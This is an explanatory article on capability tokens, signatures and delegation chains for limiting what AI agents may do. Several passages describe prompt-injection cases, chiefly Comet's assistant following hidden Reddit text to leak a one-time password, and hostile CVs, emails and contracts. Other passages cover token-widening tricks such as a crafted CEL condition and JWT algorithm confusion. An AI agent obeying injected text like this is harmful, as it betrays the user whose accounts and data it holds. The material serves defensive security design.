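# Capability tokens and delegation chains for AI agents: signatures, scope, identity and revocation

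## What a capability token is and why agents are given them

A capability token is a signed digital record that allows its holder to take specified actions on specified resources within specified limits. An AI agent, meaning a language model that calls software tools to carry out a task, presents the token when it needs a tool, and software in front of the tool checks the token before allowing the call. If the agent hands part of its task to another agent, it can also give that agent a narrower token. The sequence of tokens from the party who first gave permission to the agent that finally acts is called a delegation chain.

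The idea comes from operating systems of the 1960s, but its use for AI agents is recent. Most designs for agents are research prototypes or individual Internet-Drafts, proposals that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that standardises internet protocols. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) also addressed the subject in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

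### An agent with its user's login

The simplest way to let an agent act for someone is to give it that person's login. *Agentic Browser Security*, published in August 2025 by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib of the browser company Brave, describes how an attacker could exploit this in Comet, a rival browser from Perplexity with a built-in AI assistant. In their demonstration, a user asked the assistant to summarize a Reddit page on which a comment contained hidden instructions. The assistant followed them. It copied the user's email address from their Perplexity account page, started a login that sent out a one-time password, read that password in the user's Gmail, and posted both in a reply to the comment, which let the attacker take over the account. Perplexity issued fixes, but Brave found in later tests that they only partly solved the problem.

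Each request looked normal on its own. A browser with a valid session for the mailbox sent Gmail a request to read a message, and Reddit received a comment from a logged-in member. Both services correctly identified whose session it was, but nothing in the requests showed that a stranger had chosen them.

The attack is a case of prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a document, web page or tool result as if it were an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes text typed into a web form, can be reliably prevented because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation.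 It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely preventable. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler had already found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A few months later, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that another firm, Barracuda, had found emails designed to manipulate both the human reader and the AI assistant.

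The hostile text injected into Comet's assistant did damage because the assistant could do anything the user could. This is called ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to everything a program does because of who it runs as. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for anyone it deems worthy. Unix file permissions work this way. When a program asks to open a file, the system allows or refuses the request according to the account the program runs under, and the program presents no credential. Summarising a web page requires permission to read only that page, but Comet's assistant also had access to the user's mailbox.

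### The confused deputy

The same fault appeared decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX and kept usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

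Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and someone with legitimate access might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but soon found programs that needed more than two authorities. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to keep them apart. This made it a confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

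The Comet case is very nearly the same, with a Reddit comment in place of the file name, but an agent is harder to fix. Hardy's compiler was ordinary code, so its designers could give it a way to specify which authority to use. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers should put their effort into safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. David C also recommends a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While reading a stranger's email, an assistant could then use only the tools its owner would let that stranger use. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude many useful assistants, but hostile text could not change the limit.

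### Lists kept by the resource, permissions carried by the holder

Most computer systems decide who gets in using an access control list. The resource, or the system that guards it, keeps a list of users and what each may do. With a capability, the holder keeps the record of permission and presents it with the request. In Hardy's remedy, the compiler would have a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. Each capability would both identify a file and authorise writing to it, so a user without one for the billing file could not have made the compiler write there just by giving the file's name.

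Miller and colleagues call it a myth that access control lists and capability systems are equivalent, though on paper the two can look like one table, read by rows or by columns. Part of their case is that capability systems can distinguish between programs more finely. Someone has to keep an access control list up to date, so in practice its entries are user accounts, which change slowly, and every program a user runs gets the same treatment. Capability systems can give each running copy of a program its own permissions. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), of Accenture Labs, apply the argument to AI agents in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*. Agents may be numerous and short-lived, so a list that needs an entry for each of them scales badly.

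Delegation makes lists even harder to maintain. *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of a firewall in front of the US Defense Department's network. A list of everyone with access would be huge, and it would need a second list of the people entitled to edit it, since nobody in the Army should decide who in the Navy gets through. The firewall would end up storing a copy of the department's organisation chart. With signed permissions, it stores one entry, the Secretary of Defense's key. The Secretary signs permissions for subordinates, who sign narrower ones for theirs, down to an enlisted man who may use one protocol and may not pass the permission on.

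One advantage of access lists is that the owner can see everyone who has access in one place, and can remove someone's access by deleting a line. A permission that someone else holds is harder to take back.

### From operating systems to signed records

Dennis and Van Horn (1965) set out the original scheme in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, a conference paper published in 1966. Every computation had a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to an object and specified the actions permitted on it, such as reading, or reading and writing. A process could start a subordinate process with an empty list and copy capabilities into that list from its own. *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of the first such machines, names a timesharing system on MIT's PDP-1 computer as the earliest to use the scheme. It also describes the unfinished Chicago Magic Number Machine,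 which had an operation for producing a version of a capability with reduced rights. This operation is now called attenuation, which means deriving a token that grants no more than its parent.

Later systems, including Hardy's KeyKOS, turned capabilities into references to objects. A program can address and use an object only if it holds a reference to it. Miller and colleagues explain that in these object-capability systems, one program can pass a capability to another only if it already holds a capability that reaches the other program. A designer can therefore keep authority inside a group of programs by giving them no capabilities that reach outside the group.

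All this depends on an operating system or language runtime that stores capabilities where programs cannot tamper with them. Two computers with different owners share no such system, so they rely on digital signatures, which let a recipient detect tampering wherever the capability has been. SPKI, the 1999 scheme behind the firewall example, bound a permission directly to a cryptographic key and let the keyholder delegate all or part of it. Later designs, such as macaroons, let a holder add restrictions without asking the issuer.

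Miller and colleagues class SPKI certificates with physical keys, which their owner can copy for anyone, so the move to signed records gave up the confinement that object capabilities offered. The comparison suggests a second weakness. An agent with several tokens has to choose one for each call, as a person with several keys has to choose one for each door. If the agent's software tries every token until one works, a hidden instruction can use the authority of all of them, and the agent is back in the position of Hardy's compiler.

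### What goes into a token

For example, a user who wants a briefing drawn from a company's documents might authorise an orchestrator, an agent that plans the job and assigns its parts. The orchestrator delegates the searching to a research agent, which starts a short-lived sub-agent to search one collection, the contracts. The user is the principal, the person or organisation under whose authority the agents act. The root issuer, perhaps the company's login server or an app that holds the user's own key, signs the first token and sets the most that the chain can grant. Each agent is the holder of its own token.

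A token's scope is the set of actions, resources and argument values it permits. Suppose the orchestrator may search the document index, read files, and send email to the user. The research agent gets only the search tool, with at most 100 results per query. The sub-agent gets the same tool for five minutes, but only for the contracts and with at most 20 results. Subramanian and Sengupta use the example of a holiday, where the user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator lets a flight agent hold seats for up to $1,500 but not, at first, pay for them.

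The arrangement depends on signatures. Each party has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it can give to anybody. It uses the private key and the exact contents of a record to compute a signature, which anyone with the public key can check. A valid signature shows that someone in control of the private key signed exactly those contents. If someone changes the limit from 20 results to 200 after signing, the check fails. The check doesn't establish the real-world identity of whoever controls the key. It also doesn't show that the agent presenting the token is the one the signer had in mind, since a signed record is as easy to copy as any other file.

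*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, proposes a typical set of fields. This version of the draft expired in September 2026. In its format, the orchestrator would sign the research agent's whole token, which would contain roughly the following.

| Field | Label in the draft | Content for the research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | `jti` | A string unique to this token |
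| Signer | `iss` | Fingerprint of the orchestrator's public key |
| Holder's key | `cnf` | The research agent's public key |
| Scope | `authorization_details` | The search tool, at most 100 results per query |
| Issue time and expiry | `iat`, `exp` | 10:00 and 10:30 |
| Place in the chain | `del_depth`, `del_max_depth` | Step 1, with step 2 as the last allowed |
| Link to the parent | `par_hash` | Fingerprint of the orchestrator's token |

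The draft has no field for the user's name because any agent along the chain could enter a false name, and no signature check would catch it.

### What happens at the tool

When the sub-agent calls the search tool, it sends the three tokens of the chain and a fresh signature of its own to the enforcement point. This is the software in front of the tool, and it checks four things before allowing or refusing the call.

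- Who signed? The enforcement point accepts certain public keys in advance as valid roots, and each of these is a trust anchor. The first token must carry a signature that matches one of them, and the holder of each token must have signed the next.
- What does the chain allow? The call has to fall within the scope of the last token, and no token may grant more than its parent.
- Who is presenting it? The fresh signature is a proof of possession: it shows that the sender controls the private key that belongs to the last token. A thief with only a copy of the tokens cannot produce it.
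- Is it still valid? Every token has an expiry, a time after which it is invalid without anyone acting. Somebody may also have withdrawn it early, which is revocation.

Almost all of this can be done by offline verification, which uses the tokens and a trust anchor without contacting the issuer. Checking expiry requires only a clock. Revocation is harder because the enforcement point has to receive word of it from an outside source.

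Agents already have common protocols for much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives a model's software a uniform way to find and call tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) does the same for agents that call other agents. OAuth, an older standard, lets a user give one application access to an account held elsewhere without sharing the password. Once the user approves, an authorisation server issues the application a token with limited access. Zhou and Zhang (2026), who survey the field in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that A2A and MCP's authorisation rules, which build on OAuth, standardise coarse permissions and how the two ends identify themselves. In Niyikiza's example of a very coarse permission, the token an agent uses to check flight availability also lets it buy the ticket and charge the corporate card.

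A capability token limits which actions reach a tool, but it does not make the agent's judgement sound. If one of the contracts contains hidden instructions to email the whole collection to an outside address, the sub-agent may try to follow them, but the attempt fails because its token does not permit email. Zhou and Zhang argue that information an agent picks up along the way can influence its decisions without granting it authority. But if the hidden instructions are to leave out every contract with a certain supplier and the sub-agent complies, each search it makes is within scope, all the signatures are valid, and the user receives a misleading briefing. The instructions may also travel upwards in the sub-agent's report to the orchestrator, whose token is the widest of the three.

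## How Ed25519 signs a token and ties it to a holder

Niyikiza requires all implementations of the draft to support Ed25519 for token signatures and lets them add other schemes. *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017), usually cited as RFC 8032, describes Ed25519 in enough detail to program it.

### The signature step by step

Ed25519 does arithmetic with points on a curve, which are the pairs (x, y) that satisfy −x² + y² = 1 + dx²y². Here d is a fixed constant, and all calculations wrap round at the prime number 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which gives the scheme its name. A formula combines any two points into a third in a way that behaves like addition. Adding an agreed point B to itself n times gives a new point, nB. A computer can do this quickly by repeated doubling, even when n has 250 binary digits. The scheme's security depends on the assumption that nobody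 can work out n from nB. The multiples of B repeat after L steps, where L is a prime a little above 2²⁵², so calculations with the multipliers wrap round at L ("mod L").

The private key is a seed of 32 random bytes. Its holder runs the seed through SHA-512, a hash function that turns any input into 64 bytes that look random, and splits the result in half. The first half, with five of its bits set to fixed values, becomes a secret number a. The holder keeps the second half, called the prefix, for signing. The public key is the point A = aB, which fits in 32 bytes.

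To sign a message M, here the exact bytes of a token, the holder takes four steps, in which H stands for SHA-512:

1. Compute r = H(prefix, M) mod L. This is the nonce, a number that must serve for one message only.
2. Compute the point R = rB.
3. Compute h = H(R, A, M) mod L.
4. Compute S = (r + h·a) mod L.

The signature is R followed by S, each 32 bytes long. An enforcement point that has the message, the signature and the public key recomputes h and tests whether SB = R + hA. The two sides match for a genuine signature because SB = (r + ha)B = rB + h(aB).

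For example, suppose L were 101, with a = 7, r = 20 and h = 5. Then S = 20 + 5·7 = 55, and 55B is the same point as 20B + 5(7B). The enforcement point receives the points 20B and 7B, but not the numbers 20 and 7. If someone alters the token after signing, the hash changes, say to 6, and the right-hand side becomes 62B, which no longer matches 55B. A forger who does not know a could try choosing S and h first, then solving for the R that balances the equation. But R is part of the hash input, so the forger would need an R that happened to produce the chosen h.

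The nonce has to be different for every message. If the holder in the example signs a second message with r = 20 again and its hash is 9, then S = 83. Anyone who sees both signatures can divide the increase in S, 28, by the increase in h, 4, to get the secret number, 7. Some older schemes draw r from a random number generator, and a generator that repeats a value can reveal the key this way. Josefsson and Liusvaara note that good randomness is surprisingly hard to ensure and that numerous security failures have resulted. Ed25519 calculates r from the message and the secret prefix, so a new message gets a new nonce without any random number. A sub-agent that signs hundreds of calls in five minutes therefore needs good randomness only once, for its seed.

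Josefsson and Liusvaara put Ed25519 at about the 128-bit security level, meaning an attack with ordinary computers should take around 2¹²⁸ steps. They also describe a related scheme, Ed448, with 57-byte keys, 114-byte signatures and a 224-bit security level. They recommend Ed25519 where 128 bits are enough, partly because it has many more high-quality implementations.

### The alternatives: RSA and shared secrets

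RSA, an older signature scheme based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, would also work, but at the 128-bit security level its signatures take 384 bytes instead of 64. Generating an RSA key also requires searching for two large primes, while an Ed25519 key takes one hash and one multiplication, which is convenient when every short-lived sub-agent gets its own key. The March 2026 version of Niyikiza's draft recommends Ed25519 for its compactness but also lists RSA as acceptable.

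HMAC is faster than either. The sender computes a hash from the message and a shared secret, and the recipient checks the hash by computing it again. This means that anyone who can check a token can also make one. If the search tool held the secret, an attacker who broke into it could also issue tokens for the email tool. The IETF's *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), another Internet-Draft, raises this objection to macaroons, which use HMAC. Niyikiza bans HMAC for token signatures because a shared secret also cannot tie a token to one particular holder. HMAC remains a reasonable choice when a single server both issues and checks the tokens.

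### Where implementations go wrong

A signature covers bytes, and the same data can be written as different bytes. In JSON, the text format these tokens use, one program may put the result limit before the query and another after it, or one may write 1 and another 1.0. A signature made for one version won't verify for the other. The tokens themselves avoid this problem because the signer sends the encoded bytes, and the enforcement point checks exactly those bytes before interpreting them. The problem is harder to avoid when an agent signs the arguments of a call, because the enforcement point has to compare the signed arguments with the ones that arrived. Niyikiza's draft has both sides first convert the arguments to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing any piece of JSON, with keys in a fixed order and numbers in a fixed style. The draft also rejects a token that lists the same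 tool twice, because one program might apply the first entry's limits and another the second's.

Two correct Ed25519 libraries can also disagree about whether a signature is valid. Josefsson and Liusvaara give the verification equation with both sides multiplied by 8, but allow implementers to leave out the 8. The curve has a few points that become zero when multiplied by 8, so a signer who deliberately mixes one into a signature can make it pass the equation with the 8 and fail the one without it. This doesn't let an outsider forge anything, and signatures made in the normal way pass both. But a dishonest agent could make a token that the tool accepts and the auditor's software later rejects. In *Taming the Many EdDSAs* (2020), Chalkias, Garillot and Nikolaenko tested popular libraries on such edge cases and found that most did not follow the latest recommendations. All programs that check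 the same tokens should use the same equation.

Some libraries have accepted altered copies of valid signatures. Because the multiples of B repeat after L steps, S + L satisfies the equation whenever S does, so a verifier has to reject any S that is not below L. The sample Python code in RFC 8032 makes this check, but the line meant to reject signatures of the wrong length creates an error without raising it, so a valid signature with extra zero bytes on the end still passes. Josefsson and Liusvaara warn against using the code in production. An altered copy grants nothing new, but an enforcement point that detects repeated requests by their signatures would miss it. Detecting them by an identifier inside the signed text is safer.

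The most damaging of these mistakes is to take the verification algorithm from the token itself. Niyikiza's tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common format for signed records, and each has a header, written by the sender, that names its signature algorithm. An attacker can put "none" there and leave the signature out, and a careless library will accept the token. If a server expects RSA signatures, an attacker can also change the header to HMAC and compute the HMAC with the server's RSA public key as the secret. A library that takes its algorithm from the header then runs HMAC with the key it has on file, which is the same public key, and the result matches. Niyikiza requires enforcement points to keep their own list of permitted algorithms and to check separately, for each token in a chain, that its algorithm is on the list and suits the type of key.

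### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

Most OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever has them. A holder-bound token also requires a proof of possession with every request. In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) justify this requirement by noting that a client must show its token to every server it uses, and any of those servers might be malicious and use the token elsewhere. Issuers could restrict each token to one server, but they say many deployments have found this prohibitively cumbersome.

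DPoP, a published IETF standard, adds proof of possession to OAuth as follows.

1. The client makes a key pair. When it asks the authorisation server for a token, it attaches a proof, a small JWT that contains its public key and carries a signature made with its private key.
2. The authorisation server issues a token bound to that public key.
3. For every later request, the client signs a new proof. It covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
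4. The receiving server checks the signature, confirms that the proof and the token refer to the same key, and compares the other details with the request in front of it.

The server can also supply a nonce for the client to include in the next proof. This nonce is an unpredictable value, unrelated to the nonce r in Ed25519, and it shows that the client made the proof after receiving it.

A DPoP proof does not cover the body of a request. Fett and colleagues chose to sign only a minimum of each request because HTTP messages are hard to reduce to one canonical form. Signing so little works for services that give each operation its own address, but MCP sends all calls for a server's tools to one address and puts the tool's name and arguments in the body. The proof for a harmless search would also match a request to delete a file on the same server. Niyikiza's proof covers the tool and its arguments,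 so it needs the canonical form described above.

| | DPoP | Niyikiza's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the token by | A hash of the token (`ath`) | The last token's identifier (`aat_id`) |
| Describes the request by | Method and address (`htm`, `htu`) | Tool and arguments (`aat_tool`, `hta`) |
| Names the destination | In the address | In an optional field (`aat_aud`) |
| Shows freshness by | Time, identifier, optional server nonce | Time and identifier |

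### A stolen token, with and without a key

Suppose the sub-agent in the briefing example has a token for the contracts, valid from 10:02 to 10:07. At 10:04:00 it searches for "termination clauses". A logging service stores the whole request, and a thief can read the log. This leak is realistic because, as Niyikiza points out, agents' tokens pass through model context, tool results and messages between agents, where other components can see them.

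If the tokens are bearer tokens, the thief copies them and searches for whatever seems valuable, such as prices, bank details and suppliers' names. The limit of 20 results applies to each search, but nothing limits the number of searches, so the enforcement point allows them all until 10:07.

If the token is bound to the sub-agent's key, the thief cannot use it to search for "prices", because the old proof covers the words "termination clauses" and the thief cannot sign a new one. The thief can still resend the recorded request unchanged. Niyikiza recommends accepting proofs whose timestamps are at most 30 seconds ahead of or behind the enforcement point's clock, so a copy sent at 10:04:20 succeeds and one sent at 10:04:40 fails. If the sub-agent's clock is 30 seconds fast, its proofs stay usable for about a minute.

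To close this gap, an enforcement point must remember each proof's identifier until the time window has passed, and refuse repeats. Niyikiza requires this for payments, deletions and other actions with side effects, and considers the time window sufficient only for read-only calls "where duplicate execution is harmless". A repeated search doesn't change the contracts, but it gives the thief a copy of the results, so confidential reads need the same protection as payments. If several enforcement points accept the same tokens, they must either share their record of identifiers, which means the check no longer works entirely offline, or require each proof to name the enforcement point it is for.

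Malicious code that gets temporary use of the signing key can also defeat the time window by signing proofs with future times and sending them elsewhere for later use. Fett and colleagues describe this attack in web browsers and counter it with an optional server nonce. Niyikiza's draft has no equivalent, because the holder chooses everything in the proof. An attacker can therefore keep using stockpiled proofs until the token expires, which is another reason to keep token lifetimes short.

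Messages between agents may also be a weak point. In a June 2026 reply to Niyikiza's request for review, Neil pointed out that only the last token in the chain comes with a proof of possession, and asked what stops the last agent from sending an earlier token back to the orchestrator. A tool call using that earlier token would fail, because the enforcement point would require a proof signed with the earlier holder's key. But the draft specifies that check for tool calls and leaves open how agents pass tokens to one another. If an orchestrator accepted a copy of its own token as evidence of the sender's authority, it would be treating it as a bearer token.

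### Keeping the key away from the model

All of this fails if the private key leaks. An Ed25519 seed is 32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal characters, and a model that has it in its context can repeat it. Hidden instructions could then make the model leak the key, as the Reddit comment made Comet leak a one-time password. The thief could sign proofs from any machine for as long as the tokens remain valid. Software outside the model should therefore hold the key and make the signatures, so that the model only has to request a call.

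Current practice is far from this. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an Astrix Security analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. In 2025, malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, and used AI tools already installed there to search for secrets.

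Ganesan proposes adapting passkeys, which replace passwords for people, for use by agents. A passkey is a key pair for a single website. The private key stays on the user's device, often in secure hardware, and the browser lets it sign only for the right site. Passkeys require a gesture from the user at each login, so an agent working alone can't use them. In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator holds a different hardware key for each combination of agent and service. The software that runs the agent reads the service's address from the live connection and passes it to the authenticator, so the model can't choose which address the signature covers. If hidden text sends the agent to an attacker's server, the authenticator has no key for that server.

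The user sets the agent's limits in advance by signing a mandate with their own passkey. The mandate lists the permitted services and actions and marks those that need fresh approval. For these, the authenticator sends a summary of the exact action to the user's phone, and the user's signature covers only that action. The service sends a new challenge each time and checks that a counter in the agent's signatures has risen. If it hasn't, that suggests someone has cloned the agent's key.

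Secure hardware signs with a key without releasing it, so an intruder can't take the key and use it elsewhere. Ganesan defines four levels for how well an agent protects its key. At level 0, the key is in ordinary software. Level 1 covers keystores without hardware isolation, and level 2 covers dedicated security chips such as those in laptops. Level 3 adds hardware that also isolates the agent's code. A service could accept searches at level 0 but require level 2 and human approval before an agent publishes software.

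Even with the key in hardware, an attacker who controls what the agent reads can get it to request anything the mandate permits, and the hardware will sign the request. Malicious programs on the same machine might also request signatures. Ganesan's authenticator refuses programs it did not launch, but someone with administrator rights can defeat this software check. The paper presents a design without an implementation, so its claim that the scheme would have blocked the Nx theft is untested. Ganesan also doubts that people would read approval requests carefully. I think keeping the key separate from the model is the part most worth copying now, because it doesn't require special hardware or changes to services' protocols.

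### Quantum computers and larger signatures

A large enough quantum computer could calculate the secret number a from the public key A and so forge any signature. Josefsson and Liusvaara wrote in 2017 that Ed25519 was "perfectly safe" on reasonable projections of classical computers, but that a quantum computer would break it and Ed448 about equally easily. Switching to Ed448, which uses a larger curve, would therefore not protect against this attack.

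The danger depends on how long a key or signature must be trusted. Someone who records encrypted messages today may be able to read them in twenty years, but a forged signature on the sub-agent's token is useless after the token expires at 10:07. A trust anchor may stay in use for years, and anyone who worked out its private key could issue root tokens with any scope, so root issuers should change first. Records of who authorised what are also at risk if they must serve as evidence long after the signing.

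The US standards institute NIST finalised a replacement, ML-DSA, in 2024, and in a draft plan that November it proposed to stop allowing Ed25519 and similar schemes after 2035. Niyikiza advises designing key management so that a new algorithm can take over without changes to the token's structure. The smallest version of ML-DSA has public keys of 1,312 bytes and signatures of 2,420 bytes, so switching to it would increase the keys and signatures in the example's three tokens and one proof from 352 bytes to 13,616. Niyikiza warns that chains of two or more tokens already tend to exceed the 4 to 8 kilobytes that common web servers accept in a request's header, and recommends sending them in the body, which ML-DSA would make necessary.

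## How a token states what an agent may do

A signature shows that nobody has changed a token since it was signed, but not that its limits suit the task. If the user wanted a search of the contracts and the root issuer signed a token for the whole document index, every signature check would still pass. How closely a token can match the task depends on the language its issuer uses to write the scope.

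### Four ways to write a permission

In the briefing example, the sub-agent may search only the contracts, with at most 20 results per query. Here is that permission in four forms, from coarsest to finest.

| Form | The sub-agent's permission |
|---|---|
| OAuth scope string | `documents.search` |
| Action and resource | `search:contracts` |
| Tool with argument constraints | `search_index`, with `collection` equal to "contracts", `limit` from 1 to 20, and any `query` |
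| Logic rule | `check if tool("search_index"), collection("contracts"), limit($n), $n <= 20;` |

An OAuth scope is a short string whose meaning the service fixes in advance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani et al., 2026) points out that a string such as `files.read` does not specify which documents the task concerns, who may receive them or how many calls the agent may make. A service could define a string for a particular set of contracts, but it would then need one for every collection and every limit. The IETF's *OAuth Mission* (2026) notes that even a more detailed OAuth permission describes authority but not the task it serves.

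Limits can also disappear when software converts a precise policy into a coarse credential. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly, but then issues a credential for sending mail in general, so the mail service would accept it and deliver the summary to Bob too.

A fixed string can't describe every task. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to move a quarter of their balance to another bank. The amount depends on the balance, which the issuer may not know. The paper proposes that servers treat the user's written task as the authorisation and accept only the operations that follow from it. A token could also work if trusted software first read the balance and then signed the token for the exact amount.

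An action-and-resource pair at least identifies what the agent may act on. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines a scope S = (R, A, D, X), where R is a set of resources, A a set of action types and D a set of data classes, such as public or confidential. X contains pairs of actions that the agent may not combine. When one agent delegates to another, the two scopes combine as follows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

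When two scopes are combined, the result permits only what both permit, and every ban in either scope applies. Bans help because two actions that are harmless separately can do harm together. For example, an agent that may read contracts and send email can leak a contract. Enforcing a ban on such a combination requires a record of the agent's earlier actions. Keeping resources and actions in separate sets loses the information about which action applies to which resource. If an agent may read contracts and write reports, the sets contain both resources and both actions, so they don't rule out writing to the contracts.

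### The closed-world rule

Niyikiza's draft lists the permitted tools and attaches constraints to their arguments. The sub-agent's entry would look like this:

```
"search_index": {
  "query":      { "constraint_type": "wildcard" },
  "collection": { "constraint_type": "exact", "value": "contracts" },
  "limit":      { "constraint_type": "range", "min": 1, "max": 20 }
}
```

A wildcard accepts any value. The range has a minimum of 1 because a range with only a maximum would also accept −1, which some programs treat as "no limit".

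If the entry for a tool is empty, the agent may call the tool with any arguments. If the entry names at least one argument, the enforcement point works in what Niyikiza calls closed-world mode and refuses any call that includes an unnamed argument or omits a named one. Suppose the search tool has an optional `send_to` argument that emails the results to an address. If the enforcement point ignored unnamed arguments, an agent whose token limited only the number of results could still email them to any address. The rule also blocks calls that use arguments the tool's developer added after the issuer signed the token.

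The rule is easy to get wrong. A token that constrains only `limit` permits no useful search, because the enforcement point will refuse any call that contains a `query`. To permit any search with up to 100 results, the issuer also has to add a wildcard for `query`.

In delegation, if the parent's entry for a tool names any arguments, the child's entry must name exactly the same ones. Adding or omitting an argument would allow calls that the parent's token forbids, because that token requires every argument it names and permits no others. So if the orchestrator leaves `collection` out of the research agent's token, the research agent cannot restrict the sub-agent to the contracts. The orchestrator has to anticipate the restriction and either include a wildcard for `collection` or leave the whole entry empty, which removes the limit of 100 results.

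### When one permission is narrower than another

Niyikiza defines attenuation with sets. Let C(T) be all the combinations of tool and arguments that token T permits. A child token is valid only if C(child) ⊆ C(parent). Time and depth have rules of their own, and some other designs add a budget. In full, a child is no wider than its parent if it passes five comparisons:

- **Tools:** the parent's token includes every tool in the child's.
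- **Argument values:** the parent's constraints accept every value that the child's accept.
- **Expiry:** the child expires no later than the parent.
- **Depth:** the child is one step further along the chain, and the last permitted step has not moved back.
- **Budget:** the child's ceiling is no higher than the parent's.

The sub-agent's token passes the first four checks. It allows the same tool as the research agent's token, but its limit is 20 instead of 100 and it expires at 10:07 instead of 10:30. It also takes the second and last delegation step.

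A program has to compare the constraints themselves, because a query can be any text, so the sets C(child) and C(parent) are infinite and cannot be compared item by item. Comparing ranges or lists takes a few lines of code, but comparing names requires knowledge of the domain, since a program cannot tell from the strings `records.summary` and `records.read` which is narrower. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes that the ordering of scopes remains specific to each domain.

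Text patterns and general rules are harder still to compare. Comparing two regular expressions, a common notation for text patterns, can take impractically long, and for richer rule languages no method works in every case. Niyikiza therefore accepts only pairs that pass a simple test of their form. The table shows how the draft treats some pairs.

| Parent's constraint | Child's constraint | Is the child narrower? | Draft's result |
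|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1 to 20 | Yes | Accept |
| Contracts or invoices | Contracts | Yes | Accept |
| 1 to 100 | Either 10 or 20 | Yes | Reject |
| Pattern `*.pdf` | Pattern `report*.pdf` | Yes | Reject |
| Pattern `/data/*` | Pattern `/data/reports/*` | No | Accept |

Rejecting a child token that is narrower than its parent is inconvenient but safe. The last row shows a mistake in the draft. The draft defines `*` as matching any text without a slash, so `/data/*` matches `/data/q3.pdf` but not `/data/reports/q3.pdf`. But when patterns end in a star, the comparison uses only the text before it, and Niyikiza gives the pair in this row as an example of valid narrowing. The enforcement point then tests the call's arguments against the last token only. An agent holding the child token could therefore read `/data/reports/q3.pdf`, which the parent token does not allow. Letting the star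 match slashes would fix this. Niyikiza warns that these comparison rules are the novel part of the design and that their formal verification is unfinished.

The draft also allows constraints in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions, and these open another way to widen a token. Suppose the parent's condition is `amount < 10000`. A dishonest holder could write this for the child:

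`(amount < 10000) && true || amount < 1000000`

The child's condition begins with the parent's, so a check that compared only the beginning would accept it. But CEL applies "and" (`&&`) before "or" (`||`), so the condition allows any amount below 1,000,000, a hundred times the parent's limit. Niyikiza requires the child to repeat the parent's condition word for word inside brackets and to put each addition in its own brackets after an "and". The enforcement point verifies this by counting brackets. It must skip those inside quoted text, because a holder could use them to make the count wrong.

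### Biscuit's checks and AIP's profiles

Biscuit, a token format from the Eclipse Foundation, avoids these comparisons. It uses a form of Datalog, a language in which a program draws conclusions from facts and rules. A Biscuit token is a series of signed blocks, and each holder can append a block with further checks. When a call arrives, the enforcement point supplies facts about it, such as the tool's name and the time, and runs the checks in every block. All of them must succeed. In the example, the orchestrator and the research agent might add these:

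```
check if limit($n), $n <= 100;
check if collection("contracts"), limit($n), $n <= 20;
```

A request for 50 contracts passes the orchestrator's check but fails the research agent's. If the research agent had written 200 by mistake, the orchestrator's check would still refuse anything above 100. Nobody has to work out whether one rule is narrower than another, so a mistake like the one with `/data/*` could not give the child extra access. The drawback is that the enforcement point must run rules written by other parties, some of whom it may have no reason to trust.

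*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, a research prototype that builds on Biscuit and has code in Python and Rust. The protocol defines three profiles to keep the rules manageable.

- **Simple:** the user supplies the permitted tools, a budget, a maximum depth and an expiry. The library writes the checks from four fixed templates, so the user needs no Datalog.
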